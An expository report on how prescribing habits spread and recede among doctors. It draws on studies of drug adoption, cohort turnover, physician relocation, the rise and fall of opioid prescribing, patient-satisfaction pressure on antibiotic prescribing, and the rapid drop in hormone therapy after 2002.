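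Some drugs spread much faster. The arthritis painkillers rofecoxib and celecoxib took 1.75 and 1.58 years. The fitted curve for rofecoxib implies a q of about 4 a year, roughly ten times the typical value. By contrast, the estimate for fluconazole, which treats fungal infections, was 23.3 years. That figure is an extrapolation, because fluconazole arrived in 1992 and the data end in 2009. Estimates for other drugs that were still spreading when the data ended are uncertain for the same reason.

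These times describe prescriptions as a whole. *Adoption of new drugs by physicians* (Garjón, Azparren and colleagues, 2012) covers individual doctors in Navarre, a region of Spain, after eight new drugs were launched. Among family doctors who came to prescribe a drug regularly, the median time to the first prescription was three to six months for six of the drugs and ten months for the other two. Specialists usually started earlier. For tiotropium, a treatment for chronic lung disease, the median was one month for lung specialists and three for family doctors.

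The Spanish data also show that prescribing can keep rising for years after most doctors have started, because they prescribe more often. Between the sixth month and the thirty-sixth, the number of family doctors prescribing tiotropium rose from 215 to 264, while the average number of prescriptions per prescriber rose from 3.5 to 8.5 a month. Total monthly prescriptions roughly tripled. An approval-seeking habit could deepen in the same way if doctors who at first give in to an occasional patient later give in to many. The national prescribing rate would then lag behind the number of doctors with the habit.

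### How much of this is imitation

In the Australian study, q was larger than p for 84 of the 103 drugs, which Dunn and colleagues take as a sign that doctors were mostly influencing one another. But the shape of an adoption curve is weak evidence of influence. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when rain starts and people in the street all open their umbrellas, they are reacting to the rain and not to each other. If outside pressure grows over time, adoption will also speed up, and the acceleration may look like imitation in a fitted model.

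The best-known case is a study of the antibiotic tetracycline by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, published as *Medical Innovation* in 1966. They followed prescriptions by 125 doctors in four Illinois towns after the drug's launch in November 1953, and asked the towns' doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice or discussed their work with. Researchers came to cite the study as evidence that new treatments spread from doctor to doctor.

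*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) argues that the study attributed the effects of marketing to imitation. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. When the study's researchers asked doctors what first influenced them to use the drug, 57% named a sales representative and 7% a colleague. Colleagues mattered more toward the end of the decision, with 28% of doctors naming a colleague as their last source of information and 5% a sales representative.

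Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalyzed 17 months of the original data. They estimated how a doctor's chance of starting tetracycline in a given month depended on how many of that doctor's contacts already used it. Before they accounted for advertising, a doctor with the most exposure to users had two to three times the odds of starting as a doctor with none. When they added the number of advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines, the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant in any of the four versions of the analysis, while Lederle's advertising had a clear effect.

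This undermines the original evidence for imitation but does not prove that doctors did not imitate each other. The advertising figures were national, so they were the same for every doctor, and they rose over the same months as adoption. This makes the effects of advertising and imitation hard to separate in such a small sample. The remaining estimates for imitation ranged from slightly negative to moderately positive. Tetracycline was also a poor test of imitation because it closely resembled antibiotics doctors already used, so they had little reason to ask colleagues about it.

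Other studies found that imitation played a modest role. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) concluded from the Illinois data that imitation was not the main reason tetracycline spread. A later study of doctors in Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, found that both marketing and imitation affected whether a doctor adopted a product, and estimated that imitation added about 11% to the effect of marketing.

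### How far a drug can stand in for a habit

Adopting a drug is only a stand-in for adopting an approval-seeking habit. Unlike a drug, a habit of giving in to patients has no launch date, no name and no company paying to promote it, so it might spread more slowly. But patients also put pressure on doctors, and that pressure doesn't stop when an advertising campaign ends.

Doctors may also have a stronger motive to copy an approval-seeking habit than to copy the use of a new drug. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics may lose patients to colleagues who do, as the hospital physician in Shandong reported, while a doctor who is slow to try a new blood pressure drug loses little by waiting. Van den Bulte and Lilien list this kind of competitive worry among the ways adoption can spread, along with sharing information and wanting colleagues' approval. The drug studies could therefore overestimate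 or underestimate how long an approval-seeking habit takes to spread.

One rough historical check comes from a 1956 report by Peterson and colleagues, cited by Van den Bulte and Lilien. Peterson's team spent about three days with each of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina. Two-thirds of these doctors gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection, without trying to find out whether the cause was viral or bacterial. Penicillin had been on general sale in the United States since 1945, so the practice had become common in little more than a decade. Some of the doctors may have prescribed out of caution or enthusiasm for the new drugs rather than to please anyone, but the prescriptions were the same either way.

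### Turnover

The longer careers last, the more slowly newcomers change a profession through cohort replacement. Suppose doctors' careers last 35 years, equal numbers of doctors enter and leave each year, and practicing doctors never change their habits. Newcomers then replace about 2.9% of the profession each year. If every newcomer has a habit that no older doctor has, the habit reaches 10% of the profession after 3.5 years, half after 17.5, and 90% after 31.5. In a profession that has long grown by 2% a year, the habit spreads slightly faster, reaching half after about 14.5 years.

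Newcomers rarely differ so completely from their established colleagues. If 60% of established doctors have a habit and only 30% of newcomers do, the share of all doctors with the habit falls by less than one percentage point a year and is still 45% after 17.5 years.

Opioid prescribing shows how a profession's habits can change as younger practitioners replace older ones. In *The Relationship Between Provider Age and Opioid Prescribing Behavior*, Baker, Kessler and Vaska (2022) compared doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants of different ages, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They adjusted for specialty, county and some patient characteristics. In 2010, prescribers aged 30 to 34 supplied an average of 6.3 days of opioids per patient, while those aged 70 or older supplied 11.5. By 2015, the gap had widened from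 5.2 days to 6.1.

Over the same five years, the average for all prescribers fell from 9.5 days to 8.6. But among those in the data in both the first and last years, it rose from 9.6 to 9.8. The overall decline therefore seems to have come mostly from older prescribers leaving and younger ones arriving. The comparison may overstate the effect of this turnover, because it also left out prescribers who were missing from one of those years for other reasons, such as writing very few prescriptions.

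A profession with 35-year careers replaces one-seventh of its members in five years. If the members who leave prescribe about 11 days per patient and their replacements about 5, the average falls by a little under 0.9 days, close to the decline Baker and colleagues observed. Turnover alone can therefore lower the average by nearly 10% in five years, but only when newcomers prescribe less than half as much as the people they replace.

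An age gradient can have causes other than each generation keeping the habits it started with. Older doctors may prescribe more because they have aged, or because their patients are sicker in ways the records miss. In the Medicare data, older prescribers also prescribed more anti-inflammatory painkillers, so they may be more willing to treat pain in general.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer doctors prescribe antibiotics more carefully. Becker's Hospital Review's *Late-career physicians more likely to prescribe long antibiotic courses* describes a study of 10,616 family doctors in Ontario, which found that mid- and late-career doctors were more likely to prescribe courses of more than eight days. Barros's *Are patients getting antibiotics* reports a similar finding from 2026, that American oral surgeons earlier in their careers tended to prescribe fewer antibiotics. But the survey *Antimicrobial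 prescription KAP among physicians in primary care institutions in Southwest China* found that doctors with up to five years of experience scored lower on prescribing practice than more experienced colleagues. Where new doctors prescribe less carefully than established ones, turnover could spread a bad habit instead of removing it.

### How long training lasts

Cohort replacement spreads a habit only as long as newcomers keep it. American doctors acquire many of their habits in residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* summarizes a study of 2,851 primary care doctors. Overall, doctors who had trained in the highest-spending regions spent about 7% more per patient than those who had trained in the lowest-spending ones. The gap was up to 29% among doctors in their first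 seven years after residency, but there was no significant difference among those 16 or more years out.

The study compared doctors at different stages of their careers rather than following the same doctors for 16 years. The older doctors had trained in an earlier period, when regions may have differed less, so part of the apparent fading may be a difference between generations.

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,714 individual specialists in internal medicine who took their first certification exam in 2002, practiced in a different region from where they had trained, and took another exam about ten years later. Some questions had a conservative correct answer, such as watching and waiting instead of ordering a test. Among doctors with the same initial score on these questions, those in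 the regions with the most intensive care scored at about the 44th percentile a decade later, compared with about the 53rd for those in the least intensive regions.

That difference is small, and each doctor's later exam had only about 16 such questions. The exam also tested whether doctors knew when to hold back, not whether they would do so when a patient wanted something done. Still, a decade of work appears to have undone some of what these doctors learned in training.

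If habits from training fade, turnover changes a profession much less than it would if they lasted. Suppose medical schools taught every new doctor to refuse unnecessary antibiotics, and the resulting difference between new and established doctors shrank steadily to zero over 16 years. With 35-year careers, the average difference across the profession would level off at 8/35, or about 23%, of the initial difference, unless established doctors also changed their practice.

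A change of doctor affects patients' care much more quickly. In *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care*, Fadlon and Van Parys followed Medicare patients whose primary care doctor had moved away or retired, and found that the new doctor's practice style had large effects on their care. *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization and Some Implications* found that antibiotic prescriptions among patients whose general practitioner had left showed a lasting fall of about 0.25 percentage points from a baseline of 1%, but it found no clear evidence that differences between the old and new doctors' styles explained the fall.

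### What happens when a doctor moves

Researchers can separate personal habit from the effect of surroundings by studying doctors who change workplaces. A habit should persist after the move if it belongs to the doctor and change if it depends on the surroundings.

*The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2016) applied this idea to American cardiologists treating heart attacks. They could begin with drugs or perform an early catheterization, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The share of patients who had the procedure within two days varied widely between regions. Among 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients between 1998 and 2012, Molitor identified 3,089 who had moved between regions.

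For each move, Molitor compared the change in the cardiologist's own catheterization rate with the difference between the two regions' rates, which he calculated without the mover's own patients. In the study's published version, he puts the change at 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference. A cardiologist who moved from a region with a rate of 40% to one with a rate of 50% would raise their own rate by six to eight points. The change happened within the first year, and rates did not change further over the next seven.

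Before moving, cardiologists bound for high-rate regions had treated patients much as their colleagues did, which suggests they were not simply choosing places that already suited them. The result was nearly the same when Molitor counted only patients in hospitals that could perform the procedure, so equipment was not the main explanation. It also held for patients who saw just one cardiologist on their first day, so it did not simply reflect new colleagues making the decision.

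The speed of the change is hard to explain as learning. Molitor found that cardiologists' rates did not keep drifting toward the local average for years after a move, as they should have if doctors gradually revised their beliefs by watching new colleagues. Cardiologists who moved more than eight years after finishing their specialist training also adapted about as much as those who moved earlier, although learning should have changed experienced doctors less.

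Cardiologists who moved to hospitals with lower rates of early catheterization kept more of their old practice than those who moved to hospitals with higher rates. They were quicker to increase their use of the procedure than to reduce it. Early catheterization is often good medicine, so approval-seeking habits may not follow this pattern. If they did, a doctor would pick up such a habit at a new workplace more easily than lose it.

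In *Providers, Peers and Patients*, Avdic and colleagues studied cardiologists in Sweden who changed hospitals. The cardiologists quickly adapted their choice of stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, to their new workplace. To separate the influence of colleagues from that of the hospital itself, the researchers used differences in which doctors happened to be working on the same day. They found that the two influences were about equally strong and that patients' outcomes hardly changed when doctors conformed.

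### Whether other doctors adapt as much

The workplace may influence doctors less in medicine as a whole than in cardiology. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, studied Medicare doctors in all specialties and measured how much care patients received from each doctor they saw. When doctors moved to a new region, this amount immediately moved only about 40% of the way to the new region's average, then changed little in later years. The rest of the difference stayed with the doctor, partly because doctors keep their specialty when they move. Among cardiologists alone, the researchers found, as Molitor had, that surroundings mattered more than the individual doctor.

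The lower figure is probably the better guide for a habit of giving in to patients. Treating a heart attack involves a team, a protocol and expensive equipment, whereas a doctor can prescribe an antibiotic alone, unseen by colleagues. Consistent with this, little of the variation in antibiotic prescribing among the Australian trainees described earlier came from differences between practices.

A doctor's type of practice can still affect prescribing. *The Effect of Organizations on Physician Prescribing* (Bundorf, Kessler and Lalwani, 2023) compared the opioid prescriptions that primary care doctors wrote for Medicare patients in 2014 and 2018. Doctors who worked alone in 2014 and had joined a group by 2018 reduced their prescribing by 3.35 to 4.63 days per patient more than doctors who stayed on their own, a difference equal to 13.3% to 18.4% of what solo doctors had been prescribing. Doctors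 who left a large group to work alone increased their prescribing by 6.69 days relative to those who had been solo throughout.

Across both years, solo doctors prescribed about 11.5 more days per patient than group doctors, so those who joined a group closed roughly 30% to 40% of the gap. That is close to the figure Badinski and colleagues found for doctors in general. With only two years of data, Bundorf and colleagues could not tell whether the change took weeks or years. Doctors who were already becoming more cautious might have been more likely to join a group. But doctors who never switched showed similar differences between solo and group practice, which makes it less likely that only unusual doctors were switching.

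Colleagues' ages also seemed to influence how doctors prescribed. Doctors whose colleagues' average age was in the thirties prescribed 3.66 fewer days than doctors of the same age whose colleagues averaged 65 or older. The average age of a doctor's colleagues affected prescribing about as much as the doctor's own age did, except among the youngest doctors. Turnover can therefore change prescribing indirectly, because each young doctor who joins a group may slightly alter how the others prescribe.

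Bundorf and colleagues did not establish why working alone leads to more opioid prescribing. One possibility is that nobody else in the practice reviews what a solo doctor prescribes. Competition may also contribute, because a doctor whose income depends on patients coming back has more reason to please them. The solo doctors worked in more competitive markets, and the paper cites evidence that doctors prescribe more opioids when they compete with nurse practitioners for patients.

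### Why quick individuals make a slow profession

A cardiologist who moves can change habits within a year, yet a new drug in Australia typically took eight years to approach peak use. These findings are compatible because moving changes one doctor's surroundings at once and leaves everyone else's almost unchanged. Only 1% to 2% of the cardiologists in Molitor's data moved in a given year. About as many went to regions with higher rates as to regions with lower ones, so their adjustments largely canceled out in the profession's average.

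The average shifts only if surroundings change for many doctors at once. This is difficult partly because those surroundings include other doctors. A doctor who would readily refuse antibiotics in a practice where everyone refused them may keep prescribing them in a practice where nobody else refuses, and the colleagues may be in the same position. Patients' expectations add to the difficulty, since people who have received antibiotics for every past cold will probably ask for them again.

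Doctors can respond quickly when an authority changes the rules they work under. In Navarre, the health service required prior authorization for etoricoxib, a painkiller in the same family as rofecoxib, until two years after its launch. Garjón and colleagues counted 44 family doctors prescribing it in the twelfth month after launch and 48 in the twenty-fourth, when the requirement ended. A year later, there were 124. The health service employed these doctors and paid for their patients' prescriptions, so it could change the rule for all of them at once. In most countries, thousands of practices, hospitals and insurers make such decisions separately, and each can take years to follow the others.

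## Opioid and antibiotic prescribing under pressure to please patients

American doctors prescribed more and more opioid painkillers through the 1990s and 2000s and have been cutting back since about 2011, so researchers can roughly date both the spread of this habit and its correction. Pleasing patients was one cause, but probably not the main one. Prescribing antibiotics for viral infections is a clearer case of approval-seeking, but its history is much harder to date.

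### The rise and fall of opioid prescribing

Opioids such as oxycodone and morphine relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can kill. Because some are much stronger than others, researchers convert prescriptions to morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine that would have the same effect.

Guy, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Vital Signs* that the amount of opioids supplied in the United States rose from 180 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) per person in 1999 to a peak of 782 in 2010, then fell to 640 in 2015, still more than three times the 1999 level. The 2010 amount would have given everyone in the country a typical prescription's daily dose for about 13 days.

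Doctors had previously prescribed opioids mainly for severe short-term pain, recovery from surgery and end-of-life care. Most of the increase came from a new use, treating chronic pain in people without cancer. These patients take the drugs for longer and tend to receive higher doses, so the total amount prescribed can grow much faster than the number of patients.

Opioid doses began to fall before the number of prescriptions did. Between 2010 and 2015, the average daily dose dropped from 58 to 48 morphine milligram equivalents, and high-dose prescriptions became 41% less common. The number of prescriptions per person held steady until 2012, then fell by 13% in three years. But the average prescription kept getting longer, from 13.3 days' supply in 2006 to 17.7 in 2015. Guy and colleagues suggest that doctors were starting fewer new patients on opioids while existing patients kept taking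 them. People who have taken opioids for 90 days are unlikely to stop, so a doctor who no longer prescribes them to new patients may still renew old prescriptions for years. The total amount prescribed can therefore fall well after doctors have changed how they treat new patients.

The latest official figures count prescriptions, not MME. CDC's *Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* (2024), updated in August 2026, show a fall from 46.8 prescriptions per 100 people in 2019 to 35.4 in 2024. The Hospitalist quotes estimates from the data company IQVIA of the amount prescribed per adult over a longer period.

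| Measure | Early figure | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME per person | 180 (1999) | 782 (2010) | 640 (2015) |
| MME per adult | 134 (1992) | 790 (2011) | 366 (2019) |
| Prescriptions per 100 people | 72.4 (2006) | 81.2 (2010) | 35.4 (2024) |

The methods differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row, and even the last row combines two slightly different counts. In the first row, the habit seems to have receded more slowly than it grew, with the amount rising by about 55 MME a year and falling by about 28. In the second, it seems to have receded faster, with the amount rising by about 35 a year and falling by 53. The second row includes more of the 1990s, when prescribing was still low, and four more years of decline.

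None of these figures measures how much of the prescribing was unnecessary. Guy and colleagues had no data on why doctors wrote each prescription, so they could not tell unnecessary prescriptions from appropriate ones. Long-term prescribing has fallen, but millions of people still receive it, according to a 2026 study described in the University of Michigan's *Long-term opioid prescribing fell, but millions still receive extended opioid therapy*.

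### Marketing, guidelines and concern about pain

According to *Clinical Knowledge and Trends in Physicians' Prescribing of Opioids* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2021), the rise in opioid prescribing began when drug manufacturers marketed opioids to primary care doctors as safe and effective, and supported advocates who argued that doctors were undertreating pain. Many people particularly blame Purdue Pharma, which aggressively promoted its drug OxyContin in the 1990s.

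At about the same time, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many guidelines began to recommend opioids for pain, although there was very little evidence that they worked better than the alternatives. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes how pain became the "fifth vital sign", which nurses had to assess along with blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and temperature.

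Much of the concern behind these changes was sincere. Many patients had gone without adequate pain relief, and the people who wrote the standards misunderstood how addictive opioids were. A doctor who prescribed opioids because he or she honestly believed they were safe was making a mistake, but was not seeking approval. A doctor might also write a single prescription to follow a guideline, to act on what a sales representative had said and to please the patient, and national totals can't separate these motives.

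*Opioid prescribing patterns among medical providers in the United States, 2003-17* found that most providers wrote most of their prescriptions below the recommended thresholds. So heavy opioid prescribing never became nearly universal among American doctors, even at the peak.

### Whether satisfaction scores added to the problem

Medicare surveys people after hospital stays, publishes each hospital's results and uses them to set part of what it pays the hospital. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* lists three questions about pain once included in the survey: whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Critics argued that these questions gave doctors a financial reason to prescribe opioids.

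The timing suggests that satisfaction scores were not a main cause of the rise in opioid prescribing. Medicare began scoring hospitals for payment in July 2011, when the amount of opioids prescribed per person had already peaked. Hospitals had surveyed patients before then, so doctors may have felt some pressure earlier. But the Medicare survey covers hospital stays, and most of the growth in prescribing was for chronic pain, which is treated largely in doctors' offices.

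Some evidence suggests that hospitals responded to the payments. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes a study that compared matched groups of hospitals and found that pain management was the only survey measure the payments improved. It also notes that doctors reported feeling pressure to prescribe opioids to raise scores. However, hospitals can also improve a pain score by checking on patients more often or using other drugs, so a higher score alone is not evidence that doctors prescribed more opioids.

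Studies of prescribing itself have found little connection between opioid prescribing and patients' ratings. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* reports on a study by Lee and colleagues of surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals. In the hospitals that prescribed the least, 69.5% of patients said that their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in those that prescribed the most. The researchers counted prescriptions only for patients with one insurer, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

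Doctors who reduce opioids do not seem to lose much approval either. Lagasse's *Opioid epidemic* describes a study of nearly 2,500 patients at the health system Kaiser Permanente who had taken high doses for at least six months. Those whose doctors reduced the dose were no less satisfied with their care. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) likewise found no change in satisfaction scores after a New York hospital system began prescribing fewer opioids for hip surgery, but only 25 of the 113 patients had their operation after the reduction began.

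These results show that prescribing more opioids brought little or no reward, but doctors might still have prescribed them for fear of a bad score. If doctors at every hospital felt the same fear, a comparison between hospitals would not reveal it. The survey scored hospitals rather than individual doctors, and the Quality Reporting Center (2016), a Medicare contractor, called the effect of the pain questions on hospital payments negligible. A doctor who heard only that satisfaction affected pay might not have known how small the effect was.

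Officials removed the questions in stages anyway. In April 2016, the American Hospital Association (2016) supported a redesign, partly because asking whether patients had needed medicine might imply that medicine was the best or only way to treat pain. That November, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, removed the pain questions from the payment formula. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, CMS knew of no scientific studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing but acted "in an abundance of caution".

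The change affected payments from fiscal year 2018, but hospitals' pain scores remained public, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The U.S. Pain Foundation reported that in January 2018 the survey began asking how often staff had talked to patients about their pain instead of how well staff had controlled it. That November, CMS (2018) decided to drop these questions too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019. Removing the pain questions had taken about three and a half years from the hospital association's letter.

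Opioid prescribing had already been falling for several years when CMS changed the formula, so the change cannot have started the decline. Satisfaction scores may have led some hospital doctors to prescribe more opioids, but marketing, the guidelines and the belief that opioids were safe explain far more of the national rise.

### An uneven decline

Some kinds of doctors cut back on opioids much more than others. Bradley Stein and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared the average amount prescribed per clinician in 2008–2009 and 2017–2018, as reported in The Hospitalist.

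| Group | MME per clinician, 2008–2009 | MME per clinician, 2017–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 99,255 | 29,234 | −70.5% |
| Psychiatrists | 50,464 | 16,533 | −67.2% |
| Oncologists | 51,731 | 20,941 | −59.5% |
| Surgeons | 220,765 | 111,904 | −49.3% |
| Dentists | 22,345 | 13,126 | −41.3% |
| Adult primary care | 651,489 | 390,841 | −40.0% |
| Pain specialists | 1,020,808 | 863,141 | −15.4% |
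| Advanced practice providers | 112,874 | 138,459 | +22.7% |

Emergency physicians cut their prescribing by the largest percentage, but they had been prescribing much less than primary care doctors. In absolute terms, the average primary care clinician's prescribing fell by nearly four times as much as the average emergency physician's.

Emergency physicians probably found it easier than pain specialists to cut back on opioids because they mostly treat new pain and seldom see the same patient for years. They can prescribe less by not starting patients on opioids. Pain specialists have many patients who already take them, and have to persuade those patients to reduce the dose or stop.

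Part of the fall in primary care occurred because advanced practice providers, mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took on more patients and wrote more of the prescriptions. Medicare figures in *Opioid Prescribing Has Significantly Decreased in Primary Care* (Pristell, Byun and Huffstetler, 2024) allow a rough estimate of this effect. Between 2013 and 2020, primary care physicians cut their prescribing by 410 million days' supply, from 1.03 billion to 620 million. Over the same period, advanced practice providers' share of the total rose from 11.4% to 22.3%, which works out to about 115 million extra days. Even if all of those days had come from primary care physicians' patients, the transfer would explain little more than a quarter of the fall.

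The Medicare data in the previous section suggested that turnover accounted for most of the decline between 2010 and 2015, but individual doctors can also change a great deal. *Temporal Factors Associated With Opioid Prescriptions for Patients With Pain Conditions* followed 12 clinicians in one urban emergency department from 2013 to 2017. All 12 reduced the share of their patients who received opioids from them, by between 45% and 62%. One clinician's share fell only from 17.6% to 14.1% in the first three years, then dropped to 8.1% in the fourth. The study covered a single department, but turnover cannot explain the decline among these 12 because it followed the same people.

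Orthopedic surgeons reduced their opioid prescribing more slowly. *A Work in Progress* reports that their opioid prescriptions fell by about 16% between 2014 and 2018, from 53.0 to 44.5 per 100 Medicare patients.

### Doctors' knowledge and their prescribing

Gray and colleagues tested whether better-informed doctors were quicker to change. They matched 10,246 internal medicine specialists to their scores on a certification exam that doctors take about ten years after qualifying in the specialty. They examined 55,387 visits by Medicare patients with new low back pain, leaving out patients who already had an opioid prescription. Doctors prescribed opioids at 21.6% of these visits.

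In 2009–2011, doctors in the top quarter on the knowledge exam prescribed opioids about as often as those in the bottom quarter, at 22.4% and 21.9% of visits after adjustment for patients and practices. The rates were still similar in 2012–2014. By 2015–2017, the rate in the top quarter had fallen to 18.0%, while the rate in the bottom quarter was essentially unchanged at 22.6%.

This supports the view that guidelines had a large influence. While the guidelines favored opioids, the most knowledgeable doctors prescribed them as readily as anyone else. Those doctors' prescribing clearly fell only when medical societies were reversing their advice, some years after evidence about overdose deaths began to accumulate. If doctors had prescribed opioids mainly because they gave in to patients, there would be less reason to expect the drop to follow the guidelines so closely or to occur only among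 better-informed doctors.

But the exam did not measure how willing a doctor was to refuse a patient. Doctors in the bottom quarter were also much more likely to work alone, which other research has linked to heavier opioid prescribing. Gray and colleagues adjusted for this, but not for every possible difference in the doctors' patients or working conditions.

### Antibiotics and patients' ratings

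In the telemedicine study by Kambam and colleagues, described earlier, patients gave somewhat better ratings after visits that ended with an antibiotic. The company had trained its clinicians, partly through role-play, to avoid unneeded antibiotics and explain their reasons. They prescribed antibiotics at 9.8% of visits for colds and similar infections and 30.2% of visits for bronchitis, which was almost 75% and 50% lower, respectively, than published telemedicine rates. The company's ratings were still higher than those in earlier studies of services without such training. The comparison was not controlled, and the company's patients may have expected antibiotics less in the first place.

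But refusing takes more effort. Each extra minute of a visit raised the odds of five stars by about 3%. At that rate, a clinician would need to talk for about 32 more minutes to raise the odds as much as prescribing an antibiotic did, and the average visit lasted nine minutes. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the length of a normal visit, but it shows why a busy clinician might prefer to prescribe.

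### What patients want and what doctors think they want

In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013) studied adults in 13 European countries who saw a doctor or nurse about a cough. Of the 2,690 patients in the analysis, 54.4% received an antibiotic. Among all patients who rated the visit, 92.6% were satisfied.

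Patients were as satisfied where clinicians prescribed few antibiotics as where they prescribed many. In Barcelona, where clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 18.3% of patients, 95.3% were satisfied, compared with 95.0% in Bratislava, where clinicians prescribed them to 87.6%. Patients recovered at about the same rate with or without antibiotics. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them.

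About 41% of patients hoped for an antibiotic, but only 10% asked for one, so clinicians usually had to guess. They recognized only about half of the patients who hoped for antibiotics, and about a third of the patients they thought wanted antibiotics were not hoping for them.

The odds of a prescription were about 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted one, compared with 2.5 times as high when the patient was actually hoping for one. Clinicians recorded their impression on the same form as the prescription, so part of this association may come from clinicians justifying a prescription by reporting that the patient wanted it. But if the association is even partly causal, some clinicians were prescribing to satisfy a wish the patient didn't have.

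The clinicians also couldn't tell whether they had pleased their patients. They thought that 108 of the 123 patients who were not satisfied with their visit were satisfied. A doctor who relies on such impressions won't learn that refusing an antibiotic usually doesn't lower a patient's opinion of the visit, so an approval-seeking habit can persist in a profession even where it earns little approval.

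### The long-run trend in unneeded antibiotics

The long-run trend in unneeded antibiotic prescribing is uncertain because studies have covered different illnesses, countries and kinds of doctor. The 1956 report from North Carolina and the recent study of Australian trainees also used different measures, so the large decline they seem to show may not be reliable. The first measured the share of doctors who gave antibiotics for every respiratory infection, the second measured the share of infections that doctors treated with antibiotics, and neither covers the years in between.

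Recent figures also vary widely. The Australian trainees prescribed antibiotics for bronchitis more than twice as often as clinicians at the American telemedicine company. The gap between Barcelona and Bratislava was even wider, although some people with a bad cough do need an antibiotic. Present-day settings differ so much that comparing one place in 1956 with another today is weak evidence of the trend.

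### Estimated times

The table gives rough times for both habits. It counts the opioid habit as starting between 1992, the first year of IQVIA's figures, and 1999, the first year of Guy and colleagues' figures.

| Span | Opioids in the United States | Antibiotics for viral infections |
|---|---|---|
| Spread time | 11 to 19 years, to the peak in 2010 or 2011 | About 11 years or less, from 1945 to 1956 |
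| Detection lag | 12 to 24 years, to between 2011 and 2016 | Unknown |
| Correction time | More than 8 to 13 years, and unfinished in 2024 | Probably more than 65 years, and unfinished |

The date when the detection lag ended for opioids is a matter of judgment. In 2011, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published evidence linking overdose deaths to the growth in prescribing. But many doctors follow their own specialty's guidelines, and medical societies were only changing these around 2015. CDC issued its guideline on chronic pain in 2016, and the American College of Physicians did not revise its ten-year-old advice on back pain until 2017. Two national guidelines had already warned about very high doses by about 2010, which may be why doses fell before the number of prescriptions did.

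It is also unclear when the correction in opioid prescribing would be complete, because nobody knows the right amount. Zero would be wrong, since some patients need these drugs, and the level of the early 1990s may have been too low. If we use that level as the target anyway, prescribing per adult had fallen about 65% of the way back to it by 2019, eight years after the peak, according to IQVIA's figures.

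The antibiotic dates are weaker. The spread time is based on 88 doctors in one state and the year penicillin went on general sale. Peterson and colleagues had noticed by 1956 that doctors were prescribing without checking for a bacterial cause, but it is unclear when most doctors and the people who advise them recognized the fault. The correction time in the table starts from 1956 and would be decades shorter if it started from later guidelines.

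Opioid prescribing has probably fallen faster than antibiotic prescribing because its harm was easier to see. Overdoses killed identifiable people, and officials counted the deaths every year. An unneeded antibiotic usually does the patient no obvious harm. The main harm comes later, when other people are infected by bacteria that have become resistant to treatment.

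## How quickly a profession can drop a habit

American doctors have been cutting back on opioids for more than a decade, and they still prescribe antibiotics for colds. But doctors have abandoned some other treatments within months. Two well-documented examples are hormone therapy for menopause and the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. Doctors seem to have prescribed both mainly because they thought they helped patients, so these cases show how fast a profession can act on news of a harm, and a habit that earns approval may be harder to give up.

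### Hormone therapy after July 2002

For decades, doctors prescribed estrogen, often with a second hormone, progestin, because they believed it was good for women's health as well as for the symptoms of menopause. American prescriptions rose from 16 million in 1966 to 90 million in 1999, according to the *Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* (2024). They stayed at that level until July 2002, when a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported that the combination raised the risk of heart disease, stroke, blood clots and breast cancer.

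Prescriptions then fell month after month. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) reported that in the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the combined pill used in the trial, were down 66% from the same period a year earlier, and those for Premarin, which contains only estrogen, were down 33%. The study projected a total of 57 million hormone therapy prescriptions for 2003, about the same as in 1995, which meant that four years of growth had been reversed in roughly one year.

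More than half of that first decline probably happened within three months. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* reports that the monthly prescription rate in one large database had dropped from 12.5% to 9.4% by then. That is a fall of a quarter, about two-thirds of the 37% fall projected nationally for 2003. The decline then continued more slowly. The Brazilian guideline puts use among American women at 25% before the trial, 11.9% in 2003–2004 and 4.7% in 2012, so nearly two-thirds of the ten-year decline came in the first two and a half years.

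Ordinary turnover among patients may explain some of this speed. In the same database, 53% of users stopped in 2001, before the trial results came out, and 67% stopped in 2002. When so many patients stop in a normal year, prescriptions fall quickly once doctors start fewer new patients on treatment. Long-term opioid patients, by contrast, rarely stop.

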